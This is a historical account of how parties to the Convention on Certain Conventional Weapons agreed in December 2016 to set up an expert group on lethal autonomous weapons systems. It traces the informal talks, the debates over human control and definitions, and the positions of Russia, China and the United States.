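# The 2016 decision to create a UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons

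## The weapons convention and its first informal talks on autonomous weapons

On 16 December 2016, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), meeting in Geneva, agreed to set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which are weapons that could select and attack targets without a human operator's direct involvement. The CCW is a 1980 treaty under which states ban or restrict weapons one kind at a time. The new group replaced informal meetings that had run for three years. How big a step this was depends on how the CCW's parties make decisions and on what earlier groups of the same type had achieved.

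### A treaty built from protocols

The main text of the CCW contains general provisions on joining, amending and leaving the treaty, while the prohibitions are in annexed protocols. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, credits this structure with making the treaty flexible enough to deal with new weapons. Under Article 4 of the treaty (United Nations, *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*, 1980), a joining state must accept at least two protocols but may choose which, so two parties can have quite different obligations. Each protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it. According to Davis, Boulanin and colleagues, in *Humanitarian arms control regimes*, the CCW had 123 parties in December 2016, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

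Three protocols from 1980 cover mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, and weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect in the body. Protocol IV, adopted in 1995, bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Protocol V, from 2003, deals with "explosive remnants of war", the unexploded and abandoned munitions that continue to kill people after the fighting stops.

The parties hold a Review Conference about every five years, where they examine how the treaty is working and can amend it, adopt a new protocol or commission further work. The December 2001 conference extended the CCW to civil wars and created a group of experts on explosive remnants of war, as Maresca reported for the Red Cross in *Second Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*. The parties also meet annually between Review Conferences and can start or renew work at those meetings.

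The parties decide by consensus at all these meetings, which means that no party objects. This practice has little legal basis. Tim Caughley of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research pointed out on the blog Disarmament Insight (2011) that the word "consensus" appears in neither Article 8 of the treaty nor the conference's rules. Under Article 8, new protocols are adopted "in the same manner as this Convention", and Rule 34 of the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) refers delegates back to Article 8. Since the negotiators of 1980 adopted the convention without a vote, later delegates took "the same manner" to mean without a vote. The political scientist Elvira Rosert (2021), in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, adds that the negotiators did not vote because they could not agree on how to vote. She also cites a 1995 opinion in which the UN's lawyers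 advised that this failure to agree had set no rule and that the conference was free to choose another procedure.

Deciding by consensus has nevertheless become firm practice, and it gives each party a veto over procedural matters as well as new treaties. In November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the other parties restricted the participation of observers, and the parties held their whole annual meeting in informal mode as a result (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). Still, consensus requires only that nobody objects, so a government that dislikes a text can let it through by staying silent.

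Rosert wants the parties to replace consensus with a two-thirds majority, because opponents of arms control have repeatedly used it to protect their military interests. She concedes that states are more willing to take part in decisions they can block, and more likely to comply with rules they have accepted. Caughley made a similar case for seeking wide agreement, but thought the mere possibility of a vote would make negotiators more focused and improve their compromise.

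### What earlier expert groups produced

In CCW practice, a Group of Governmental Experts is a formal working body of government delegations, not a panel of hand-picked specialists. It is "open-ended", meaning that any state may attend, including those outside the treaty. Campaigners may attend too, and the UN translates the key documents into its official languages. Delegations from 57 parties attended one session in March 2003, along with eight observer states, the International Committee of the Red Cross and groups such as Human Rights Watch. Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that seeks a ban on fully autonomous weapons. In *Report on Activities* (2016), she wrote that such groups had been the CCW's established way of working for two decades, on subjects from landmines to cluster munitions.

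What such a group can achieve depends heavily on its mandate, the agreed text that sets what it may discuss, for how long, and what it must produce. The group that the parties set up in December 2001, for example, had separate mandates for explosive remnants of war and for "mines other than anti-personnel mines", essentially anti-vehicle mines. In 2002 it explored both subjects. That December the parties rewrote its instructions, which the United Nations' *Procedural Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2003) reproduces. On explosive remnants, the group was now "To negotiate an instrument on post-conflict remedial measures of a generic nature". On the mines, it was "to continue to explore the issue", including the possibility of a negotiating mandate later on.

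Governments disagreed about what "instrument" meant. The United States took it to mean something without legal force, while other countries insisted that they had agreed to negotiate a binding protocol, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Agree to Negotiate on Explosive Remnants of War*. In the meeting itself, the American delegation was more neutral, welcoming a text that did not prejudge the question, according to the United Nations summary record. The looser word probably made consensus easier, and the parties still adopted a legally binding Protocol V on 28 November 2003, less than a year after the group received its mandate to negotiate. The protocol entered into force on 12 November 2006. Accounts sometimes confuse the two dates; Just Security's *CCW Review Conference* (2016), for example, gives 2006 as the year of adoption.

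The work on anti-vehicle mines produced no new protocol. China, Russia, India and Pakistan opposed the one that the United States and Denmark proposed, and the parties shelved the topic in 2007. The stronger mandate behind Protocol V does not fully explain its better result, since the parties granted power to negotiate only where they were already close to wanting an agreement. Rosert calls Protocol V fairly weak because it makes the countries where the munitions lie responsible for clearing them, instead of the states that fired them.

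Protocol IV was the encouraging precedent for people who wanted a ban on autonomous weapons. The parties adopted this ban on blinding lasers in October 1995, before anyone had used them in war, which showed that the parties could prohibit a weapon in advance. The convention's record on landmines and cluster munitions was less encouraging. In 1996 the First Review Conference produced only what Wareham calls a weak amended protocol on landmines. Canada then launched talks outside the CCW, the Ottawa Process, which led to the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. After the Third Review Conference failed to deal with cluster munitions in 2006, Norway did much the same through the Oslo Process, which led to the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008.

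The CCW's parties kept trying to reach an agreement on cluster munitions after that. By 2011 the chair of another expert group had drafted a protocol, but it would have banned mainly munitions more than thirty years old. Its supporters argued that it would at least bind major producers and users who thought the 2008 treaty went too far. Austria, Mexico and Norway feared it would set a lower standard and tabled a rival draft, but neither draft became a protocol.

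Leaving the CCW also had a drawback. By January 2021 the landmine treaty had 164 parties and the cluster munitions treaty 110, according to Rosert. Yet Boulanin and Grip noted in *Humanitarian arms control*, a 2014 survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that all the main producers and users of cluster munitions had stayed out of the ban. The most militarily important states take part in the CCW, where any of them can block the work. They can't block work done outside it, but they don't have to join the resulting treaty.

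### From the Human Rights Council to Geneva's arms diplomats

The issue of autonomous weapons reached the CCW through the UN's human rights work. In his April 2013 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Christof Heyns warned the UN Human Rights Council about robots that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention". He accepted that such machines might one day comply with the laws of war in some circumstances, and perhaps save lives. He was more concerned about whether it is inherently wrong for a machine to determine who dies, including among enemy soldiers. He asked states to adopt national moratoria on testing, producing and using the weapons, and called for a high-level panel of experts from law, robotics, ethics and the military to report within a year.

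Twenty states responded when Heyns presented the report on 30 May 2013. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014) recounts that several of them, including Brazil, France, Pakistan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States, said the subject belonged in the CCW. They can hardly have wanted the same outcome, since Pakistan was the first country to call for a ban and the United States has never supported one. That November the French ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, chaired the CCW's annual meeting and proposed three days of informal talks, which the parties extended to four. On 15 November 2013 they adopted the mandate, which a single objection would have blocked. It covered "questions related to emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems".

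The mandate was light. The chair would convene the meeting and report on it "under his own responsibility", so no government had to endorse the report. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Nations agree to take on killer robots!* (2013) nevertheless called the decision historic and looked ahead to a possible Protocol VI.

Simon-Michel chaired the first meeting on 13–16 May 2014. The UN counted 87 participating states, a record for a CCW meeting of this kind, although a breakdown elsewhere in Wareham's report adds up to 86. Outside experts opened the sessions on technical, ethical, legal and military questions, and delegates then responded. Two roboticists, Ronald Arkin and Noel Sharkey, debated whether anyone should build such weapons. Arkin called the human being "the weakest point in the kill chain" and argued that well-designed robots could behave more ethically than soldiers. He opposed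 a ban as premature but supported a moratorium until governments had agreed on definitions and knew whether the humanitarian gains were real.

France and the United States thought it was too early to define autonomous weapons, while Austria and Germany wanted the meeting to produce a more substantive definition. Sweden observed that autonomy is a continuum, which makes it hard to set a threshold. Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan called for a ban. Austria proposed that states freeze development in the meantime, but France objected that a freeze would hamper civilian research, which uses the same underlying technology. No government said it was developing fully autonomous weapons, though the Czech Republic and Israel spoke of their possible advantages.

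In November 2014 the parties agreed to a second round on almost the same terms, with up to five days instead of four. Russia, the notable sceptic, seriously doubted "the wisdom of continuing the discussion work on this topic", but it did not block the decision. Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany chaired the meeting on 13–17 April 2015. Attendance rose slightly to 90 states, 76 of them parties, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015).

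### Control or judgment

Delegates disagreed about human control at both meetings and continued to disagree afterwards. In May 2014 the British organisation Article 36 suggested in *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* that delegates concentrate on the need for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The phrase caught on quickly, and Wareham lists Austria, France, Germany, Mexico and the United Kingdom among the states that stressed it at that first meeting. She was campaigning for the idea and may have overstated its support, but Boulanin and Grip also record that Austria, Germany and Sweden insisted on it.

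A US Department of Defense directive of November 2012 required designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Heyns had praised the directive as a form of moratorium because it forbade developing and fielding such weapons unless officials followed set procedures. In Geneva, however, the American delegation used the wording as an alternative to meaningful human control. It applied the standard to all the activities involved in developing and using a weapon, and argued that weapons do not make decisions, because people set the criteria and machines match what they detect against them.

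Meaningful human control and appropriate human judgment differ mostly in timing. If a person must control each attack, a weapon that picks its own targets after launch is ruled out almost by definition. Judgment can come earlier, when an engineer sets the weapon's limits or a commander decides to send it out, and "appropriate" leaves open how much judgment each case requires. By November 2015 the United States was likewise calling meaningful human control "too narrow" and tantamount to a ban, while Israel found the concept vague, according to *Bombing, burning, and killer robots* (2015), a report by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom.

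Israel had a point, since Heyns himself had noted that a supervisor with the power to override a robot may be unable to use it in practice because the machine often works in nanoseconds. Formal control may therefore amount to very little. Article 36 argued that governments objecting to the phrase also promised that their weapons would always remain under human control, and that if they meant it, they ought to be able to explain what that control consisted of.

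### The November 2015 mandate

When the parties met again on 12–13 November 2015, a year before a Review Conference, many of them, including Austria, China, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands and Switzerland, called for more formal discussions than another round of expert presentations, for instance in an open-ended GGE. Russia was willing to keep talking but said that it was "premature to step up the mandate" for a technology with no working models.

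The parties settled on a third informal meeting, of up to five days, in April 2016. Its mandate repeated the earlier wording, with the chair again reporting in a personal capacity, but added that the meeting "may agree by consensus on recommendations for further work" for the Review Conference to consider that December. Ravinatha Aryasinha of Sri Lanka, who chaired the November talks, called this a "stepping up of the mandate" and an important step forward, in a statement from the Permanent Mission of Sri Lanka (2015). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed the addition but complained that the mandate as a whole "lacks ambition". The 2014 and 2015 meetings had produced only non-binding chairs' reports. In April 2016 delegates could send the Review Conference recommendations accepted by every government in the room, but this required Russia's agreement too.

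## How the mandate was written in April 2016

The third informal meeting of experts, on 11–15 April 2016, produced the recommendations that became the GGE's mandate. According to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), the conference that December instructed the group to work "adhering to the agreed recommendations" from April instead of writing separate terms of reference. The parties used the same formula when they renewed the group's work in 2023, according to a United Nations report on its 2024 session.

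### Four drafts in four days

Michael Biontino of Germany chaired again. Wareham counted 94 participating states, 82 of them parties to the convention. Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, who took part and had written on the subject for France's Policy Planning Staff, gives 95 (*Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy*, 2016).

Copies of a first draft circulated in the room on Tuesday morning, while campaigners were addressing the meeting to demand stronger action. Biontino said that everything in it came from the previous year's discussions and from Monday's. Delegates then negotiated for more than four hours over three rounds of informal consultations, held on Wednesday evening and during the lunch breaks on Thursday and Friday. The consultations were off the record, but campaigners attended, and Wareham spoke in the first round to ask for clear language on human control.

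Jeangène Vilmer describes two disputes over the first draft. The draft referred to a "common understanding" that lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) did not yet exist. Pakistan objected, as did the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which maintained that several states were developing them. The draft also called the CCW "the appropriate forum" for the subject. Algeria, Austria, Brazil, Cuba, Ecuador, Mexico and New Zealand wanted "an appropriate forum" instead, so that they could take the subject elsewhere. The final text made LAWS one of the CCW's "priorities", "while not prejudging discussions in other fora". This was a useful concession to supporters of a ban, because their main threat was to leave the CCW, as states had done to ban landmines and cluster munitions.

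Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) observed the meeting. In his passage of the survey by Davis and colleagues, he reports that the parties needed several long rounds to agree that a GGE was the right format at all, and that China and Russia expressed the strongest doubts. Wareham writes that most states in the opening debate explicitly supported a GGE and none spoke against it. Both accounts are probably right. Wareham was describing public statements on Monday, and a government with doubts had little need to announce them then if it could hold up the text in the consultations.

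Private talks continued on Friday until five in the afternoon, and Biontino declared the fourth draft adopted at about 5:50. China said it was not satisfied with the text but could live with it. India said it was "willing to live with" a reference to national weapons reviews if the others added "in the context of LAWS", which they did. Cuba wanted a ban, but it supported India and accepted the text "in the spirit of it being a compromise". Russia repeated that formal talks were premature but did not block the recommendations.

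### What the wording allowed

Under the recommendations, the Review Conference "may decide to establish" a GGE "in accordance with established practice". The reference to established practice meant that the group would be open-ended, with the broad participation that China and others had asked for. The word "may" left the conference free to do nothing, so supporters of the group had to win consensus a second time in December. Just Security's *The International Discussion Continues* (2016), by two people who attended, calls the recommendation non-binding, and Russia said on the last afternoon that agreeing to it "will not prejudge the results to be achieved" at the conference.

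The group's task was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". Its members would have to reach consensus, and the parties could still ignore their recommendations. The recommendations would concern options, such as whether to seek a treaty, and not the content of one. Unlike the mandate behind Protocol V, the April text gave no authority to negotiate a treaty, a political declaration or anything else.

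The group could still recommend that the parties open negotiations. Just Security observed that its options could in theory range from further discussion to negotiating an instrument to regulate or ban the weapons. The group also had to take into account "all proposals—past, present and future", and SIPRI later judged that the parties had purposefully left the mandate broad and exploratory. Under these terms, nobody could rule a proposed ban out of order or require the group to narrow the options.

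The phrase "emerging technologies in the area of" LAWS came from the 2013 mandate. It allowed governments to discuss weapons they had not defined, and which many of them said did not exist, without conceding anything about their own arsenals. It also steered the discussion towards future weapons. As Davis and colleagues point out, the CCW talks had so far excluded missile defences, sentry guns and loitering munitions, although some of these can already select and attack targets once a person has activated them. Wareham recorded that the United Kingdom argued against including existing highly automated weapons in the talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross was interested in existing systems because it expected future weapons to develop from them.

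In *UN agrees to more talks on autonomous weapons*, a report for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), Acheson (2016) thought that some governments were exploiting this focus on the future. She noted that Israel and the United Kingdom treated LAWS as a distant possibility, even though Israel's Harpy drone and Britain's Taranis aircraft suggested that the technology was much closer. The wording also kept "lethal", which Switzerland, Egypt and Ireland had questioned. Dropping the word would have made it easier to discuss attacks on objects and police use of autonomous weapons.

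The compromise term for human control was "appropriate human involvement". According to Jeangène Vilmer, the German chair introduced it because nobody had used it before, which made it more neutral than the alternatives. Biontino called it a "rapprochement" between meaningful human control and appropriate human judgment, while Wareham called it awkward. Most parties had embraced "meaningful human control" during the week, as Just Security reported, so the compromise meant the majority gave up its preferred term.

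The sentence containing the new phrase recorded a "general understanding" that "views on appropriate human involvement with regard to lethal force" were of critical importance and needed further consideration. Governments therefore agreed that their views on human involvement mattered, but not that every weapon must have a human involved or what involvement would be appropriate. Both the Netherlands and France could accept this wording. The Netherlands had just announced that it would not support deploying weapons without meaningful human control, while France argued that a weapon under such control would not be autonomous.

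### The topics and the footnote on time

The recommendations asked the group to consider the characteristics of LAWS and a working definition, along with the application of international law, especially international humanitarian law (the laws of war). A long list of further topics followed:

- compliance with human rights law, where it applies
- who is accountable, legally and politically, for what the weapons do
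- the ethics of using them
- whether they would make particular regions, or the world, less stable
- whether they would make it easier to start a war
- the danger of an arms race
- the spread of the weapons, including to and through armed groups that are not states
- cyber risks

The need for a working definition had been obvious on Tuesday, when a record ten countries set out their own. France described a mobile machine that adapts to its surroundings, selects targets and fires without any link to the chain of command. The British definition required a machine that could understand what a commander intended and why. Switzerland proposed a much wider definition, covering any weapons system that partly or fully replaces a human in tasks governed by the laws of war, notably targeting. France and the United Kingdom both thought that fully autonomous weapons might never exist, because armed forces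 would have no use for a machine they could not predict. A ban based on either country's definition might therefore not have applied to any weapon that anyone planned to build.

China, India and Russia declined to offer definitions. India called other countries' definitions "self-serving" and said they were designed to "prohibit or whitewash" the weapons. Delegates also disagreed about whether they needed a definition before discussing anything else, and campaigners saw insisting on one as a way of blocking progress. Gro Nystuen, a Norwegian expert, told the meeting that negotiators usually settle definitions at the end. The compromise was that the group would consider a provisional working definition, without having to adopt one. In November 2017, the United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* argued that the group did not need to negotiate a single working definition.

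India's late amendment on weapons reviews grew out of Wednesday's debate on the law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. The United States suggested drawing up best practices for these reviews as an interim step, and the United Kingdom argued that the reviews made a pre-emptive ban unnecessary. China pointed to the deficiencies of "unilateral self-discipline mechanisms", while India asked how often a review had led a government to reject a weapon. India presumably added "in the context of LAWS" to avoid endorsing reviews more generally.

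Much of the list concerned security, which governments had given little attention. Only China and Pakistan spoke after Thursday's presentations on regional and global stability, and three states spoke after Friday's session on proliferation and military risks. India did warn of a "high predisposition towards escalation" if two similarly equipped militaries used such weapons against each other. The list's breadth also suggested that the group was meant for learning about the weapons rather than working out specific regulation. Just Security argued that broad discussions suit governments that are still learning about a subject, whereas governments that want specific regulation need a narrower agenda.

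Delegates did not agree on how long the group should meet. Many supported about six weeks in total over 2017 and 2018, compared with roughly one week a year for the earlier informal meetings. The recommendations said only that the group should meet for an "appropriate period of time", and a footnote left the length to be decided in consultations before the Review Conference. The group would have to report on its progress to the parties in late 2017, according to the Arms Control Association, but it had no deadline for choosing an option.

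### The complaint about "options"

Acheson welcomed the proposed group but called its mandate "unambitious", given how quickly the technology was developing. At the Review Conference's preparatory meeting from 31 August to 2 September, Steve Goose delivered Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems and Incendiary Weapons*, which called the limit to "options" the weakest part of the recommendations. He said everyone already knew what the options were and "we could put them on paper in an hour or two". He asked for four weeks of meetings in 2017 to prepare for negotiations that would start in 2018 and finish within one or two years.

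Goose had a point about the options. Algeria, Chile, Costa Rica, Mexico and Nicaragua had joined the call for a ban during the April meeting, bringing its supporters to fourteen, and other governments had proposed guidance on weapons reviews. But the parties had trouble choosing between these ideas, and a bolder mandate would have needed the consent of governments that opposed negotiations. A Russian representative had warned in the closing session that Russia might withdraw from the consensus if the group became more than a place for discussion.

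Jeangène Vilmer defended the cautious approach. He thought many governments sincerely believed it was too early to ban weapons that did not exist and might have benefits, and were not just stalling while they developed them. He noted that none of the fourteen states calling for a ban could build such weapons on its own, while the most powerful states that could build them opposed even a moratorium. A text that every party could accept would at least keep those states in the talks.

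He hoped that the group would eventually produce a non-binding code of conduct, modelled on the 2008 Montreux Document on private military and security companies. Under this code, armed forces would keep autonomous weapons out of cities, retain the ability to cancel an attack, and program the weapons to hold fire and consult a commander in cases of doubt. He was writing in a personal capacity, but his position was close to that of France, which also considered a ban premature. He agreed with the campaigners that the group had to produce something, since failure would call into question the years already spent on the subject.

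The strongest argument for the April text is that Russia would probably have blocked a stronger one. But the mandate let governments content with existing law go on exploring options indefinitely. Campaigners were aware of this risk. Wareham wrote that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots supported a GGE "but not at any cost", and raised the possibility of talks elsewhere if the Review Conference failed to continue the work in a substantial way.

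Reaching Critical Will reported "widespread support" at the preparatory meeting for setting up the group, but campaigners still wanted better terms. When the Review Conference opened on 12 December, Human Rights Watch (2016) asked for three to four weeks of meetings in 2017 and a "much more ambitious mandate", with the expectation that formal negotiations would follow.

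## How the Review Conference reached agreement in December 2016

Governments gave their first formal responses to the April recommendations at the Review Conference's Preparatory Committee, which met in Geneva from 31 August to 2 September. Ambassador Tehmina Janjua of Pakistan, who would also preside over the conference in December, chaired the meeting and backed a GGE for 2017. *From killer robots to incendiary weapons* (Roele 2016) lists thirty other supporters: 27 states, the European Union, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. The states included China, despite its doubts in April, as well as Israel and the United Kingdom, neither of which wanted a ban.

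Michael Biontino presented his report on the April meeting on 1 September. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Preparatory Committee for the Fifth CCW Review Conference* (2016) lists Russia and then the United States as the first speakers to reply. Neither endorsed the group. The United States considered a formal group premature and asked for more informal discussions first. India supported "continued consideration on LAWS by the CCW", without committing itself to a particular format. Russia agreed that more discussion was needed, but pointed out that the weapons had no standard definition and were not in operation. Later in the debate, it reminded the others that the GGE was still only a recommendation.

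### Russia's objections and the replies

Russia had been making much the same case since 2015. At the April meeting it said lethal autonomous weapons did not exist, and declined to define them because the question was "complex". It also asked what meaningful human control meant and what counted as lethal. According to *Are we moving towards the prohibition of "killer robots"?*, an analysis from HSFK, a peace research institute in Frankfurt, Russia repeatedly argued that nobody could foresee how the technology would develop, so it was too early to consider restricting or banning it.

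There was also a practical worry behind this. A formal group creates an expectation of results, so a government that wants no new rules has reason to object at the start. Wareham (2016), in *Presentation to PIR Center Conference on Emerging Technologies*, acknowledged this concern when she went to Moscow on 29 September to answer Russia's objections. She said that more than thirty states had supported the group at the Preparatory Committee, a few more than Roele's list contains. She also said that Russia had "cast a shadow over the apparent consensus", but she did not mention the American reservations.

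Like Gro Nystuen in April, Wareham said that definitions come at the end of negotiations, because governments first have to decide whether to ban a weapon or restrict it. Until then, in her view, a general concept was enough, and hers was a weapon that selects and attacks targets without meaningful human control. This was unlikely to satisfy Russia, which had asked what meaningful human control was. The April recommendations contained a better reply. Russia had accepted them, and they made a working definition one of the group's main tasks, so creating the group was a way to address the lack of a definition.

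Other governments had already used the claim that the weapons did not exist to argue for a ban. According to Wareham's report on the April meeting, Egypt asked why it was so difficult to ban the weapons before they existed, if everyone agreed that they did not exist yet. Costa Rica pointed out that the parties had done this with blinding lasers. In Moscow, Wareham added that governments that said they had no plans to build such weapons would abandon that position if they feared a rival was building them. She also reminded the Russians that they had told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that such machines could undermine the ability of international law "to maintain minimal legal order".

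Just Security's analyst disputed the premise that autonomous weapons did not yet exist. The analyst wrote that some thirty countries had made or used weapons since 1980 that can select and engage targets on their own, and that Russia and the United States were among those still making and selling them. Such weapons seem not to exist only if the discussion is limited to "fully" autonomous ones. The analyst blamed supporters of a ban for this framing, which let them warn about killer robots without explaining how these would differ from weapons already in service. The framing also suited Russia, which could say there was nothing yet to regulate.

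### The opening debates

The Review Conference opened on 12 December with 89 of the 123 parties attending. *The evolutionary imperative of the CCW* (Acheson, 2016) reports that the vast majority of states that spoke about autonomous weapons that day wanted more formal and intensive work. A few hesitated, apparently out of concern about where the discussions might lead. India was more positive than it had been in September and called the subject "a test case of whether the CCW can meaningfully respond" to new technologies. The Red Cross also wanted a GGE, which it had recommended in a working paper before the conference (ICRC, 2016).

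The next day the subject went to Main Committee II, which dealt with proposals for new protocols. Ambassador Tudor Ulianovschi of Moldova chaired the committee. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Fifth CCW Review Conference* (2016), 31 states and the European Union spoke there.

EU governments had set out their position a month earlier in the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on the Fifth Review Conference of the Convention on Prohibitions* (2016). They hoped that the parties would endorse the April recommendations and set up a GGE in 2017. On 13 December, the EU's delegate gave more detail in the European Union's *Fifth Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2016). The EU wanted the group to concentrate on a working definition and on how existing international law applies. It said this work might lead to best practices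 and policy guidelines, including for national legal reviews of new weapons. It also wanted the group to look at emerging weapons rather than existing ones, and to avoid holding back civilian robotics.

These were modest aims, and the statement mentioned neither a ban nor human control. They were close to those of France, the United Kingdom and the United States, which mainly wanted to share best practices and make weapons reviews more transparent. Australia also supported the group and called on every state to review its new weapons. At the Preparatory Committee, however, Pakistan, Russia, India and China had objected to the prominence of weapons reviews in the draft declaration. India argued that the parties could not rely on reviews, since states follow no uniform practice and may keep part of the process confidential. The final declaration still included a commitment to urge states to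 conduct the reviews.

Five more states called for a ban during the week. Argentina, Panama and Peru did so on the first day, and Guatemala and Venezuela followed, probably in the committee debate on 13 December, when both spoke. This brought the total to nineteen states, up from nine at the start of the year. Three of the nineteen were not parties to the CCW. The United Nations listed Egypt at the conference as a signatory that had not ratified the treaty, and Ghana and Zimbabwe as observers from outside it. Just Security therefore counted sixteen parties calling for a ban, or 13 per cent of all parties.

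Twelve of the sixteen were Latin American, and the others were Algeria, the Holy See, Pakistan and the State of Palestine. HSFK noted that none of the nineteen was a leading innovator in military technology. The growing number put some pressure on the remaining parties but did little to bring an agreement closer, because the main developers of these weapons would have to accept it.

### China's position paper

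China came closer than any other major military power to asking for new law. Before the conference, it had mostly commented on other governments' positions without explaining its own. In *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review* (2016), China accepted that the laws of war should in principle govern autonomous weapons, but found "considerable uncertainties" in applying them. It doubted that such weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, and said they could not make proportionate decisions, which require weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. It also thought it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for the results. In China's view, national weapons reviews would not solve these problems, because they vary from country to country and their findings are not binding.

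China therefore supported "a legally binding protocol" on the use of these weapons, modelled on the ban on blinding lasers. Davis and colleagues noted that this made China the first permanent member of the Security Council to argue for new international law on the subject. Campaigners were pleased, and Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots highlighted China's paper in their statements at the end of the week.

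But China had committed itself to very little. It wrote about the *use* of the weapons and did not offer to stop developing or producing them. The precedent it chose, Protocol IV, prohibits only the use and transfer of blinding lasers, so a new protocol on that model could leave research and production unrestricted. In the meantime, China asked states only to "exercise caution" in using autonomous weapons and to prevent their indiscriminate use against civilians. It even said the weapons were especially suited to dangerous missions where there is a threat from nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The Campaign did not add China to its list of states calling for a ban.

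China also insisted on agreeing a definition first, calling it the "precondition and basis" for discussing anything else. It wanted the parties to settle levels of autonomy, the differences between automation, autonomy and remote control, and the exact role of the human. It rejected both the American term "human judgement" and the campaigners' term "meaningful human control" as too vague for this purpose. A government that controls the definition can support a binding protocol at little risk to its own programmes. Six years later, China (2022) still regarded the definition as "the key of negotiating any practical control measures", and wanted to focus on autonomous platforms that carry a lethal payload.

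China and Russia made the same complaint about definitions, but Russia saw it as a reason to delay formal talks, while China wanted to discuss definitions in depth straight away. Even so, China's paper asked only for more "expert meetings" within the CCW, which could have meant either another informal round or a GGE.

### How Russia and the United States came round

On Thursday 15 December, delegates were still negotiating the wording of the conference's decisions. In *To progress or disrupt*, Acheson (2016) compared some of them to readers of a 1944 American sabotage manual, which advised agents to make long speeches, haggle over precise wording and refer everything to committees. She did not name the states, and her criticism also covered the disputes over incendiary weapons, anti-vehicle mines and the bombing of towns and cities.

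Those other disputes show how hard it was to get anything new through the conference. Germany proposed an expert group on explosive weapons in populated areas. After a long debate, delegates deleted both "explosive weapons" and "populated areas" and agreed only that the next chair would consult on whether to put the subject on the 2017 agenda. Incendiary weapons and anti-vehicle mines each became an item on that agenda. The parties created a new body only for autonomous weapons.

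According to Just Security, even this was in doubt until Friday afternoon, because Russia had spent the week expressing concern about formal talks. Davis and colleagues report that every other party welcomed the April recommendations, while Russia repeated that a GGE was premature. But Russia "ultimately did not block consensus", as Abramson (2017) wrote in *Talks to Explore ‘Killer Robots’ Ban*, and HSFK reports that it announced it would not stand in the way. Just Security wrote that Russia "abstained", which is inaccurate because the parties did not vote.

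None of these accounts gives Russia's reason for agreeing. One likely explanation is that Russia gave up little by doing so. The group had no power to negotiate a treaty, it would work by consensus, and the parties were authorising it for only one year, so Russia could still withhold its consent at every later stage. Blocking the group would have been more awkward, because Russia would have stood alone against a recommendation it had accepted in April and given supporters of a ban a good argument for leaving the CCW, as Wareham had warned in Moscow.

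The United States had also changed its position. By December it supported the group, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Moving forward in 2016*, which likewise gives no reason for the change. *Moving forward in 2016* describes Russia as the only country that explicitly said no to formal talks. This is fair if the Americans' use of the word "premature" in September counts as a reservation rather than a refusal, but it makes their support look steadier than it was.

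The December decision was fairly close to the American position in September. The United States had joined the consensus in April and had objected only to moving to a formal format so soon. A group that could discuss best practices for weapons reviews, but could not negotiate a treaty, was compatible with American policy. Once nearly everyone else had endorsed the group, holding out would have left the United States alone with Russia. Pressure from Congress probably doesn't explain the American change of position. On 8 December nine Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Secretary of State John Kerry and Defense Secretary Ash Carter, but they asked for a pre-emptive ban, which the administration did not support.

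### The terms of Decision 1

The parties adopted the decision at their final plenary meeting on 16 December. Decision 1 established an open-ended GGE, tied it to the April recommendations and gave it ten days of meetings in 2017. The parties named Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India as chair.

The first session would take place on 24–28 April if "all of the financial and budgetary conditions" were met by 1 March, and otherwise on 21–25 August. Some states owed money for CCW meetings, and new UN accounting practices required the funds to be available ninety days before a meeting. Just Security put the cost of the group's two weeks at roughly $277,000, a small sum for 123 governments.

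The second session would run from 13 to 17 November. The group then had less than a week before it had to report to the annual meeting of the parties on 22–24 November, which would decide whether the group should continue.

Ten days was twice what the informal meetings had received each year, and the parties made no commitment for 2018. Campaigners had asked for much more time at the Preparatory Committee. Wareham (2016), in *Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, CCW Fifth Review Conference Preparatory Committee*, had reminded delegates of the proposal for six weeks over two years, and Human Rights Watch (2016) had wanted four weeks in 2017 alone.

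### Reactions

Campaigners welcomed the decision. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch (2016) called it "an important step" but warned that there was no time to lose, because "once these weapons exist, there will be no stopping them". His organisation described the group as a major step towards negotiating a ban. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in *Formal talks should lead to killer robots ban* (2016), thanked Janjua for steering the conference to a successful conclusion, but called two weeks of talks "the bare minimum required to demonstrate credible progress".

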